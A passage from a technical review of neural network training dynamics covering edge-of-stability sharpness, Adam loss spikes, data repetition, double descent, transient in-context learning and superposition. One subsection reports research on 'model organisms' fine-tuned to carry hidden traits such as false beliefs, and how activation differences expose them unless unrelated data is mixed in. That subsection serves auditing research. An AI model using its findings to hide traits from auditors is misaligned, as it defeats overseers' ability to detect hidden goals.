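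The theory for SGD with momentum is less complete than for plain SGD. There is no proof that batch sharpness itself determines when training becomes unstable. The momentum paper also defines batch sharpness as an average of ratios instead of a ratio of averages, so its values are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

### From small image classifiers to language models

The experiments that corrected the full-batch picture were also small. Andreyev and Beneventano used subsets of 8,000 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 images, along with SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and ResNet-14. The largest network in the momentum experiments was ResNet-18. Neither paper tested language models or Adam, for which the relevant curvature has to be rescaled to match Adam's steps.

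The range of learning rates matters as well. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers with ten optimizers and batches of 4,096, at learning rates from $10^{-7}$ upward. Sharpness followed the $1/\eta$ rule only at high learning rates, and at the lowest ones it fell instead of rising. But every run stopped after 200,000 updates. At $\eta = 10^{-7}$, that many updates make about as much progress as two at $\eta = 0.01$, and the loss hardly changed. Progressive sharpening may therefore be missing at the lowest rates only because the runs ended too early.

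Computing the Hessian's largest eigenvalue takes too much compute for most large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) instead measures curvature as 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next update would increase the loss. Finding that learning rate takes five or six evaluations of the loss. With this measure, the paper found progressive sharpening in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. In smaller language models, curvature fell while the learning rate warmed up and rose again when the learning rate decayed.

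Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They examined over 3,000 checkpoints of language models with 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several learning rates. They corrected for directions of negative curvature, where $1 - \eta a$ is above 1 and so the approximation diverges at any learning rate. They counted a model as being at the edge of stability if the simulation became unstable close to the learning rate used in training.

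Many but not all checkpoints were at the edge. Models left it after a large enough cut in the learning rate and did not return before the run ended. Models trained with batches below a certain size were not at the edge either. Cai and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and $\beta_2$ along with the batch size, so the threshold does not isolate the effect of batch size. Still, the threshold limits how far the small-batch results from image classifiers carry over.

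A version of the effect also occurs with Muon, a newer optimizer for language models. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* that a generalized form of sharpness still levels off in models with up to a billion weights, although they studied Muon without its usual momentum.

The rule that sharpness itself stays at $2/\eta$ therefore applies only to full-batch gradient descent. More generally, training tends to move into more curved regions until the learning rate prevents it from going further. This requires a learning rate high enough for training to reach that point before the run ends and, in language models, large enough batches.

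## Loss spikes from Adam's running average of squared gradients

Adam can make the loss spike even without rounding errors or changes in the loss's curvature. The cause is its running average of squared gradients, $v$, which sets the size of each weight's step. When the gradients shrink, $v$ shrinks too, and the steps grow relative to the gradients until training becomes unstable. If $v$ is slow to grow again, the loss spikes.

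### How the average falls behind

Adam's rule for the average can be written as a change per update:

$$v_t - v_{t-1} = (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}).$$

The average therefore falls whenever the squared gradient $g_t^2$ is below it, even if the gradient is growing. When the gradient is much smaller than $\sqrt{v}$, each update multiplies $v$ by $\beta_2$, and $v$ halves after $\ln 2 / \ln(1/\beta_2)$ updates. The last column below shows how much $\sqrt{v}$ grows after one gradient ten times as large as $\sqrt{v}$.

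| $\beta_2$ | Updates for $v$ to halve | Growth of $\sqrt{v}$ after one large gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 693 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 144% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 230% |

A weight's effective learning rate is $\eta/\sqrt{v}$, ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$. With a low $\beta_2$, this rate can quickly rise to an unstable level, but the first large gradients bring it back down. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it rises slowly and stays too high for longer.

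### Adam's stability limit

Under Adam, the sharpness limit of $2/\eta$ becomes a limit on a rescaled curvature, because every weight has its own effective learning rate. Let $H$ be the Hessian and $P$ the diagonal matrix with entries $\sqrt{v} + \epsilon$. The largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1}H$ is the preconditioned sharpness, and Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, give its limit as

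$$\lambda_{\max}(P^{-1}H) = \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$, training a single weight becomes unstable once its curvature divided by $\sqrt{v}$ exceeds $38/\eta$, where $v$ is Adam's running average of squared gradients and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For curvature 1 and $\eta = 0.001$, this happens when $\sqrt{v}$ falls below about 0.000026.

The formula assumes that $P$ stays fixed, but in Adam it changes. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained networks first with $v$ frozen at a value from the middle of an earlier run, and then with ordinary Adam. In both cases, which used full batches of small images, the preconditioned sharpness rose to about $38/\eta$ and levelled off. With mini-batches on ImageNet, the preconditioned sharpness stayed below this limit, and smaller batches gave lower values, as with SGD.

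Adam can return to stability in two ways. Large gradients can raise $v$, which shrinks the steps, or the weights can move to a flatter region. The first was more common at low learning rates and low $\beta_2$, and it let the ordinary sharpness keep rising. In the same experiments, networks trained with a higher $\beta_2$ generalized better, so lowering $\beta_2$ to prevent spikes may worsen generalization.

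### Spikes without rounding error

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) begins with the parabola $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. Gradient descent converges on it at any learning rate $\eta$ below 2. At learning rates far below that, Adam's loss fell steadily and then spiked, each time when $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ reached about 38. A parabola has constant curvature, so the spikes cannot come from the loss surface becoming sharper.

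In a run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, training crossed the stability limit at update 782. The gradient began to grow, but $v$, the running average of squared gradients, kept falling until update 845. At the normal rate of decay, those 63 updates would have raised the effective learning rate by another 37% while training was already unstable. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v$ followed the gradient closely, and the loss oscillated without a large spike. That comparison changed both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, but a small network trained with $\beta_1 = 0$ throughout also had larger spikes at higher $\beta_2$.

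A parabola has no softmax, so the rounding error behind the slingshots cannot occur there. As a further check, Bai and colleagues set both $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ to 0.001, which keeps the effective learning rate below 1, and the loss fell as low as $10^{-300}$.

In networks with many weights, crossing the limit in one direction does not immediately raise the loss, because the loss can still be falling in other directions. Bai and colleagues therefore also measured the preconditioned curvature along the gradient $g$:

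$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top \hat H g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\hat H$ is the preconditioned Hessian, scaled so that the limit is $2/\eta$ with or without momentum. In a two-layer network trained on 200 examples, the largest eigenvalue of $\hat H$ crossed the limit at epoch 179. The loss did not spike until epoch 184, when $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ also crossed the limit. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.1 at that point prevented the spike.

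They then trained a transformer with about 10 million weights on 900,000 synthetic sequences, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, $v$ for the embeddings and part of the attention layers was multiplied by 0.999003 at each update, almost exactly $\beta_2$ (0.999). This is strong evidence that the average had stopped tracking the gradients. Single values of $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ were too noisy to identify the spikes, but the lowest of three consecutive values identified all seven. One of those three values comes from the following update, so this result supports the explanation more than it shows that spikes can be forecast. Retraining with $\beta_2 = 0.9$ reduced the spikes.

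The largest test used a language model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked repeatedly with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and less often with 0.9 and 0.85. In the spike examined, gradients in some layers had shrunk beforehand and $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ exceeded the limit, as the theory predicts.

These results do not settle what causes spikes in much larger runs. Bai and colleagues tracked curvature mostly with full batches, which takes a great deal of compute for models with well over 200 million weights. They also expect changes in the loss surface and in $v$ to act together in large models, and they cannot yet separate the two. Language-model recipes also commonly use a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, which already lets $v$ react much faster.

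The mechanism also doesn't determine whether a spike is harmful. In small transformers trained on 1,800 sequences, some spikes preceded a rapid fall in test loss, some had little effect, some left the test loss stuck, and some ruined the run. The curvature along the gradient had crossed the limit in all four cases.

### Which small-scale failures predict large ones

Large models have spiked with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, described four training runs at Meta, all with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$:

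| Weights | Batch size | Learning rate | Loss spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 0.0001 | None |
| 30 billion | 8,192 | 0.0001 | None |
| 65 billion | 8,192 | 0.00006 | Moderate |
| 546 billion | 65,536 | 0.00002 | Severe |

In the largest model, the gradients of some early layers had fallen below $\epsilon$, so the weights in those layers hardly changed. Molybog and colleagues propose that successive gradients in such a layer become very similar, because its weights stay nearly the same and the large batches contain little noise. An unusual batch then raises the gradients above $\epsilon$, and many weights take nearly full-sized steps at once, which produces still larger gradients.

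They attribute the spikes to Adam but acknowledge that they had no comparable run with SGD. The batch size also grew 32-fold between the smallest and largest models, so the runs do not isolate the effect of model size. They warn that spikes reproduced at small scale may have different causes and remedies from those at large scale.

Experiments with $\epsilon$ support this warning. Bai and colleagues stopped spikes in small networks by raising it. But when Wortsman and colleagues raised it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ in a model with 4.8 billion weights, training diverged. Lowering it to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss. They had found that as models grow and the learning rate rises, typical gradients shrink until they are close to the default $\epsilon$, which makes Adam's steps too small. This test used a learning rate of 0.3, so the default may cause less trouble at the lower learning rates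 of ordinary runs.

Researchers can use small models to predict another failure more reliably, in which attention scores grow too large. These scores determine how much each token draws on the others. When they become extreme, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a single token. This is one of the two failures that Wortsman and colleagues reproduced in small models by raising the learning rate. They found that every run with a score above about 10,000 diverged, and they fitted a curve relating the largest score to model size. From the curve, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion weights would cross that level at a learning rate of 0.01, and the model did diverge when they trained it.

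This is better evidence than a resemblance between two loss curves, because they made the prediction before the large run. But their paper is about slow divergence, not sudden spikes. The slow-$v$ explanation for spikes has not yet passed a comparable test at a larger scale.

### The gap between Adam and SGD

Small experiments have also influenced what researchers believe about Adam's advantage over SGD, which is commonly thought to be large for transformer language models. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) compared the two optimizers on a model of 160 million weights with a fixed budget of 1.3 billion tokens. Well-tuned SGD with momentum matched Adam with batches of 64 sequences, but fell behind at 256 and further behind at 1,024.

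With a fixed number of tokens, larger batches also mean fewer updates. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD could catch up at larger batch sizes if it trained for longer, so it was still learning there, but slowly. At batch sizes of 8 and 16, SGD beat Adam in models with 410 million and 1 billion weights.

However, they kept Adam's $\beta_2$ at 0.95, which is probably too low for such small batches. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, argue that $v$ should average over the same number of tokens at every batch size. If the batch size changes from $B$ to $B'$ and the sequence length stays the same, their rule gives

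$$\beta_2' = \beta_2^{B'/B}.$$

Reducing the batch size from 512 sequences to one changes $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.9999. In both cases, $v$ halves after about 6,900 sequences. If $\beta_2$ stayed at 0.95 with a batch size of one, $v$ would halve after only 14 sequences.

An earlier experiment found that language models train poorly with very small batches. Marek and colleagues repeated it and called its conclusion an artifact of incomplete tuning, because raising $\beta_2$ made small batches competitive. When they tuned each optimizer separately in a model with 30 million weights, Adam, SGD and two others performed similarly at the smallest batch sizes, and the gaps between them widened as batches grew. Their advice to raise $\beta_2$ for small batches, whose noisy gradients need a longer average, is consistent with the finding that lowering it reduces spikes caused by an average that reacts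 too slowly.

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to images, DNA and molecules. In most setups, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied widely. Among the exceptions, a transformer trained on human DNA did better with Adam even at a batch size of 1, while the image network ResNet-50 did better with SGD even at 65,536.

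Small architectural changes could reverse the result. These are the gaps in training loss after one pass through a large image dataset, with batches of 1,024 and each change added to the previous ones:

| Network | Better optimizer | Gap, relative to Adam's loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD | 13.0% |
| With layer normalization instead of batch normalization | SGD | 7.3% |
| With GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU | Adam | 0.5% |
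| With convolutions that filter each channel separately | Adam | 11.9% |

One explanation for Adam's advantage is that some classes, such as common words, occur far more often than others. Zhang and colleagues reproduced a large advantage on images with similarly unequal class frequencies. When they modernized the network and limited the size of the gradients, the advantage shrank by 93%. Unequal frequencies may contribute to Adam's advantage, but they aren't enough to make it large in every setup.

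Repeating a small dataset can also hide the gap between Adam and SGD. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model for 80 epochs on 10 million tokens, both brought the training loss close to zero. With one pass over a billion tokens, SGD remained behind Adam. A toy experiment can therefore make Adam's advantage look larger by using full batches, or smaller by training until the data is memorized.

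### Settings to vary

If the loss jumps in a small Adam run, the first check is to compute the loss in float64. Raising $\epsilon$ can remove both rounding spikes and spikes caused by a slow $v$, so it doesn't show which kind occurred. The next check is to record $v$ and the gradients, which Adam already computes. If $v$ shrinks by a factor of $\beta_2$ per update while the gradients grow, the average is lagging. Repeating the run with $\beta_2$ at 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 shows whether the jump depends on it.

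For $\epsilon$, the stability limit suggests a useful value to try. The preconditioned sharpness cannot exceed the ordinary sharpness $S$ divided by $\epsilon$, so with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ it stays below the limit if

$$\epsilon > \frac{\eta S}{38}.$$

An $\epsilon$ of 0.003 is enough when $\eta = 0.001$ and the sharpness is 100. A value this large can also slow learning, so the run must continue until the training loss reaches the level where the jump occurred before.

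Batch size needs its own comparison, with $\beta_2$ adjusted by the rule above so that the averaging period stays the same. SGD with momentum is a natural alternative optimizer, but its learning rate and momentum need separate tuning at each batch size. Adagrad is a more specific control for a lagging average. It sums squared gradients instead of averaging them, so its $v$ can never shrink.

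## Repeating a small dataset for many epochs

Toy experiments usually reuse a small training set for hundreds or thousands of epochs, whereas much language-model pretraining uses each example only once. Several effects seen in small experiments depend on this repetition and weaken or disappear when every example is new.

In single-pass training, the training loss also measures generalization. From the second epoch on, the weights already depend on the examples, so the training loss underestimates the loss on new examples.

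Repeating examples also makes memorization useful. Suppose 5% of the labels in a training set are wrong at random. A network that has learned the true rule still disagrees with those labels. If the examples are repeated, it can lower its loss by memorizing the wrong labels, which would never help if every example were new.

### The same training with fresh examples

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured how much repetition changes. They trained each network twice with the same code and the same number of updates, once on 50,000 images for 100 epochs and once on 5 million images in a single pass. No real dataset of this kind was large enough, so they generated CIFAR-like images with a diffusion model and had a classifier label them. They then split the test error into two parts:

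$$\text{error with repeated data} = \text{error with fresh data} + \text{gap}.$$

The gap in error was small for standard architectures and learning rates, and often below 3 percentage points for 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks. Error here means 1 minus the probability of the correct class. So for much of training, reusing 50,000 images was almost as good as having 100 times as many.

This holds only until the network has nearly fitted its training set, which Nakkiran and colleagues define as a training error of 1%. After that, the network with fresh data keeps improving, while the one repeating its data has almost nothing left to learn from. Many toy runs happen almost entirely after this point. In the best-known grokking run, the network fitted its training data in the first 0.1% of the updates.

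### The benefit of mini-batch noise

Many researchers have argued that the gradient noise from small mini-batches steers networks toward solutions that generalize better. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared different batch sizes on both repeated and fresh data. They trained an image network, ResNet-18, on 5 million synthetic images and a small language model, GPT-2-small, on web text. They plotted the loss against the number of updates, so large batches were not penalized for using more examples per update.

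With repeated data, the loss on new examples at first followed the single-pass curves. The large-batch runs then stalled, and the noisier small-batch runs reached a lower loss. This never happened with fresh data, where larger batches had lower loss at any given number of updates.

Noise could still have led the single-pass networks to a different, worse solution. To test this, Vyas and colleagues switched some small-batch runs to large batches partway through. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, apart from a shift in time. The noise had therefore slowed these runs without leading them to a different solution.

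A quadratic loss $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$ behaves in the same way. If each gradient contains independent noise with mean zero, the average path of $w$ is exactly the path without noise, and the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \tfrac{1}{2}a\left(\mathbb{E}[w]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(w)\right).$$

Noise only adds to the variance, so it can only raise the expected loss.

Noise therefore helps only when data is repeated. Other regularization can still help in a single pass, since weight decay improved the loss in some single-pass runs. Small batches can also still take less compute than large ones.

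### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

In epoch-wise double descent, a network's test error falls, rises, and then falls again. Researchers usually demonstrate this by replacing some training labels with random ones. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) varied the share of random labels, using ResNet-18 networks of four widths on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds per setting.

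With clean labels, the test error fell steadily at every width. The temporary rise became visible at about 2.5% random labels, and only in the two wider networks. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) also found a minimum width, in convolutional networks with 20% noisy labels. Narrower networks could not fit the training data within 4,000 epochs, so they never reached the stage where the test error falls again.

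Stephenson and Lee explain the effect with a linear model that learns several independent directions in the data. If a direction has variance $x$, the share of it that the model has not yet learned after $t$ updates is

$$q = (1-\eta x)^t,$$

so the model learns high-variance directions first. Stephenson and Lee assume that label noise affects only these. The expected test error from a noisy direction is then

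$$q^2 + \frac{s}{x}(1-q)^2,$$

where $s$ is the strength of the noise. The first term is the signal that the model still lacks, and the second is the noise that it has fitted. For a slow, clean direction, only $q^2$ remains.

Two directions are enough to reproduce the curve. With $\eta = 0.1$, a noisy direction of variance 2 and a clean one of variance 0.02, the formula gives these total errors, starting from 2:

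| Noise $s/x$ | First minimum | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 2.89 | 2.00 |

Early stopping always avoids the peak, but whether it beats full training depends on the noise level. Stopping at the first minimum misses most of the improvement at moderate noise, but at high noise that minimum is the best point of the run. The ResNets followed the same pattern. At standard width, early stopping gave worse results than full training with 2.5–5% random labels and better results with 10%.

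The rise also depends on how slowly the last layer trains. Stephenson and Lee took networks from different points in training and replaced the last layer's weights with estimates of their fully trained values, computed from an approximate formula. This eliminated the rise at every noise level, and with noisy labels it gave lower test error than ordinary training. They also removed fine detail from the training images, which eliminated the rise but made the networks less accurate.

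Tuned weight decay is also a common recommendation, although the evidence for it mostly concerns other versions of double descent. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, cite earlier work in which the best setting removed the bump in test error that appears as the model or dataset grows. But one setting may not be enough. In their own experiments, the test error of several networks fell, rose and fell again as they weakened the regularization, and in a two-layer network they had to set the strength separately for each layer to remove the rise.

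These experiments all repeated their data. With fresh data, the rise should not occur, because the network does not benefit from memorizing wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a network trained on fresh noisy labels approaches the rule that picks the most probable label, while one that fits a fixed noisy dataset reproduces the noise. If 10% of the labels are random, the most probable label is still the right one.

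### In-context learning that appears and fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to use new information in its input, such as a few labelled examples, without changing its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that small transformers can acquire this ability and later lose it while their training loss is still falling.

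Singh and colleagues trained transformers that saw eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from the input. But each character also kept its label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights instead. To test for in-context learning, they assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in each new sequence, which made the stored labels useless.

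Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then slowly declined, as the network relied more on stored labels. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped training after 500,000 updates, before the decline, while most of the new runs lasted 50 million. The sequences varied but drew on only 32,000 images, so each image would have appeared about 14,000 times in a run of that length, even with one sequence per update.

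The decline was slower with more classes, and it came later when some classes were much more common than others, as with words in natural language. L2 regularization seemed to stop it. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying from the input needs smaller weights than storing all the labels, so a penalty on large weights favours copying.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, found nearly the opposite. In their one-layer transformer, in-context learning faded only if they regularized the attention head, which does the copying, more strongly than the layers that memorize. They explain this with a minimal model that adds the outputs of two separate parts. Once the model has learned to copy, its loss is approximately

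$$L \approx c\,e^{-w} + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2.$$

Here $w$ is the strength of the copying part, $\lambda$ is its regularization, and $c$ measures how much the other part has yet to memorize. Without regularization, a larger $w$ always lowers the loss, so copying persists. With regularization, the loss is lowest where

$$w e^w = \frac{c}{\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.001$, the best $w$ falls from 5.2 when $c = 1$ to 0.57 when $c = 0.001$. As the memorizing part improves, copying no longer reduces the loss enough to outweigh its penalty.

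One experiment by Singh and colleagues partly reconciles the two results. In-context learning lasted longer when they applied weight decay to the layers that probably store the labels, but still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers. So the effect of regularization depends on which part of the network it weakens. The minimal model doesn't explain why in-context learning faded in the larger transformers without any regularization. Singh and colleagues suspect that copying and memorizing compete for the same internal space, and found that wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly. The minimal model can't show this competition because its two parts are separate.

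The number of different tasks in the training data also matters. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on three kinds of problem, including linear regression, and varied the number of tasks the sequences came from. With few tasks, the networks behaved from early on as if they had memorized the training tasks, while with many they used a general method that also worked on new tasks. With an intermediate number, the general method faded during training.

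They explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and fit. Networks learn the general method first because it is simpler, but memorizing the list gives a lower training loss and eventually replaces it. The time until this happens grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. In their theory, this time can approach infinity if the two strategies make nearly the same predictions.

Nguyen and Reddy also tested the limiting case by drawing new items and labels at every update. The network then had nothing to memorize and learned to copy. In their model, $c$ stays high under these conditions, so the ability to copy should not fade even with regularization.

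### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

A dataset can also be repetitive without containing the same document twice. Safety researchers often fine-tune a language model on thousands of texts about one subject to give it a known trait, such as a false belief or a tendency to give bad advice. They call the result a model organism and use it to test methods for finding hidden traits.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that such models can make the test too easy. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. When they added this difference back to the fine-tuned model's activations, it wrote about the subject of its fine-tuning. For example, a model trained to hold false beliefs about baking answered a request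 for a joke with baking instructions.

The study covered 33 of these models, with 1 to 32 billion weights each. A GPT-5 agent with access to the activation differences identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, after at most five exchanges with the models. Without the differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with up to 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. The training texts all share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To check, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with those of the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in two of them, as expected from overfitting. It rose slightly in the third, but similar random changes also disrupted that model.

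Using fewer texts on the same subject weakened the traces, so adding more would not solve the problem. Mixing in unrelated text did help. Adding even 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts made the traces much weaker, and after adding 40,000, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, some traces remained in one model, and in another the mixture also weakened the false beliefs. Teaching a trait less well is an easier way to hide it, so a fair comparison has to check that the model still has the trait.

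Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Activation differences can therefore reveal what a model learned from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, but success on these models is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a commercial chatbot.

### Large models that repeat their data

Single-pass training is becoming less typical of large models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the amount of web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Fine-tuning already routinely repeats data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists Olmo 3, which was fine-tuned for two epochs on more than 2 million examples, and Llama 3, whose developers report "multiple epochs".

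A few repetitions do little harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million weights on up to 16 epochs of web text and compared them with single-pass runs. If a model sees $U$ different tokens and $D$ tokens in total, they define the value of a repeated token as

$$\text{value} = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U},$$

where $U_{\text{eq}}$ is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss. In a second epoch, this value was between 0.87 and 1.02, so the repeated text was nearly as good as new text. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per weight.

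The extra loss compared with fresh data depended almost entirely on one ratio:

$$z = \frac{(\text{epochs} - 1) \times \text{weights}}{\text{different tokens}}.$$

Four epochs at 20 tokens per weight give $z = 0.6$ and an extra loss of about 0.01 bits per byte. This agrees with an influential 2023 result that repeating data for up to four epochs is almost as good as using fresh data. For the grokking run on half a division table, the same ratio is about 9 million, counting each answer as one token. The formula was never meant for values this large, but they show how far some toy experiments are from even heavily repeated pretraining.

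The ratio is also why no single number of epochs is safe for every model. When the dataset was fixed at a billion tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million weights and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. Code tolerated less repetition than prose, and repeating each part of the dataset several times in a row was far worse than going through the whole dataset several times.

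Repeating only part of the data can harm a model surprisingly badly. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues kept the repeated share at 10% of all tokens and varied how often each repeated document appeared. An intermediate number of repetitions did the most damage. In their largest models, training with that number of repetitions gave the same loss that a run without repetition would reach with about two-thirds of the computation.

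Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their limits may be too strict for models trained with it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) models the harm from repetition as a penalty proportional to nearly the same ratio. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 reduced this penalty by about 70%. The strong weight decay used in many toy experiments is therefore reasonable for language models trained on repeated data, even though it looks extreme next to the standard recipe.

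Kim and colleagues found the same when they limited models to 200 million tokens and tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weight decay together:

| Weights in the model | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The largest model did worse than the one with 600 million weights under standard weight decay, but with the tuned values, the loss fell steadily as models grew. Kim and colleagues point out that the theory of double descent in regression predicts this, so a theory built on very simple models has become useful for pretraining.

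Other ways of discouraging memorization also become worthwhile. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a training loss on inputs with randomly hidden tokens and estimated that the gain was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique data. Chai and Xiong varied how repeated text was split into tokens. This raised the loss in runs of up to four epochs but lowered it at eight and sixteen, so anyone testing the method in a single pass would have rejected it, even though it works well under heavy repetition.

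The benefit of mini-batch noise could return for the same reason, since Vyas and colleagues found it in a language model trained on repeated web text. But the benefit appeared only after the repeated and single-pass curves had separated, so it probably matters little in the first few epochs. The fading of in-context learning is less likely to return, because the transformers that lost the ability had seen the same images thousands of times, and natural language has the many classes and uneven frequencies that delayed the loss.

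## Hidden layers narrower than the number of features

Synthetic data can mislead even when every example is new, because its parts usually vary independently, unlike those of real data. The best-known case involves superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French. In small networks with independent features, the directions often form regular polygons. When the data has the correlations of real text, the same kind of network places related words close together instead.

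### A pentagon in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress $n$ feature values $x$ into $m$ hidden numbers $h$ and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden layer, and $b$ contains a bias for each output. The loss is the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by the importance of each feature. The features are sparse and independent. Each is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

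With five features and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

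Suppose the pentagon's five directions have length 1 and are 72° apart, and only the first feature is active, with value 1. Before the bias, each output is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the first one, which gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four numbers are interference. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones. The bias also lowers the first output to 0.69, but lengthening all the directions to 1.20 and changing the bias to −0.45 restores it to 1.

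This works only if few features are active at once. These are the outputs for directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both active features disappear and an inactive one appears. If each feature is active 5% of the time, only about one in ten inputs with any active feature has more than one, so such errors add little to the network's average loss.

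With two hidden dimensions, gradient descent often got stuck in a worse arrangement than the pentagon, so Elhage and colleagues fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Their pictures therefore show the best solutions found for this kind of data, which a single run does not always produce.

### From the toy model to language models

The shapes also appeared in a larger version with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The features split into small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The groups were at right angles to each other, so features in different groups did not interfere.

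Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". This would explain why a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Superposition became a main motivation for sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activations into many more feature directions than the layer has dimensions.

They were more cautious about the polygons, which seemed "too elegant to be true" and, they thought, could well be partly specific to the toy model. They also tried features that were always active together. The network placed these at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not, and it sometimes merged them into one direction. The original paper therefore already had evidence that correlations change the geometry, but its correlated features came in a few simple groups.

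### Words that occur together

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture on data with richer correlations. Their first dataset had 12 features that behaved like the months of the year, with neighbouring months often active together. With fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that followed these correlations. With 6 to 10 dimensions it formed opposite pairs, as in the original work, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. The switch to pairs probably came at 6 because 12 features in opposite pairs need 6 dimensions.

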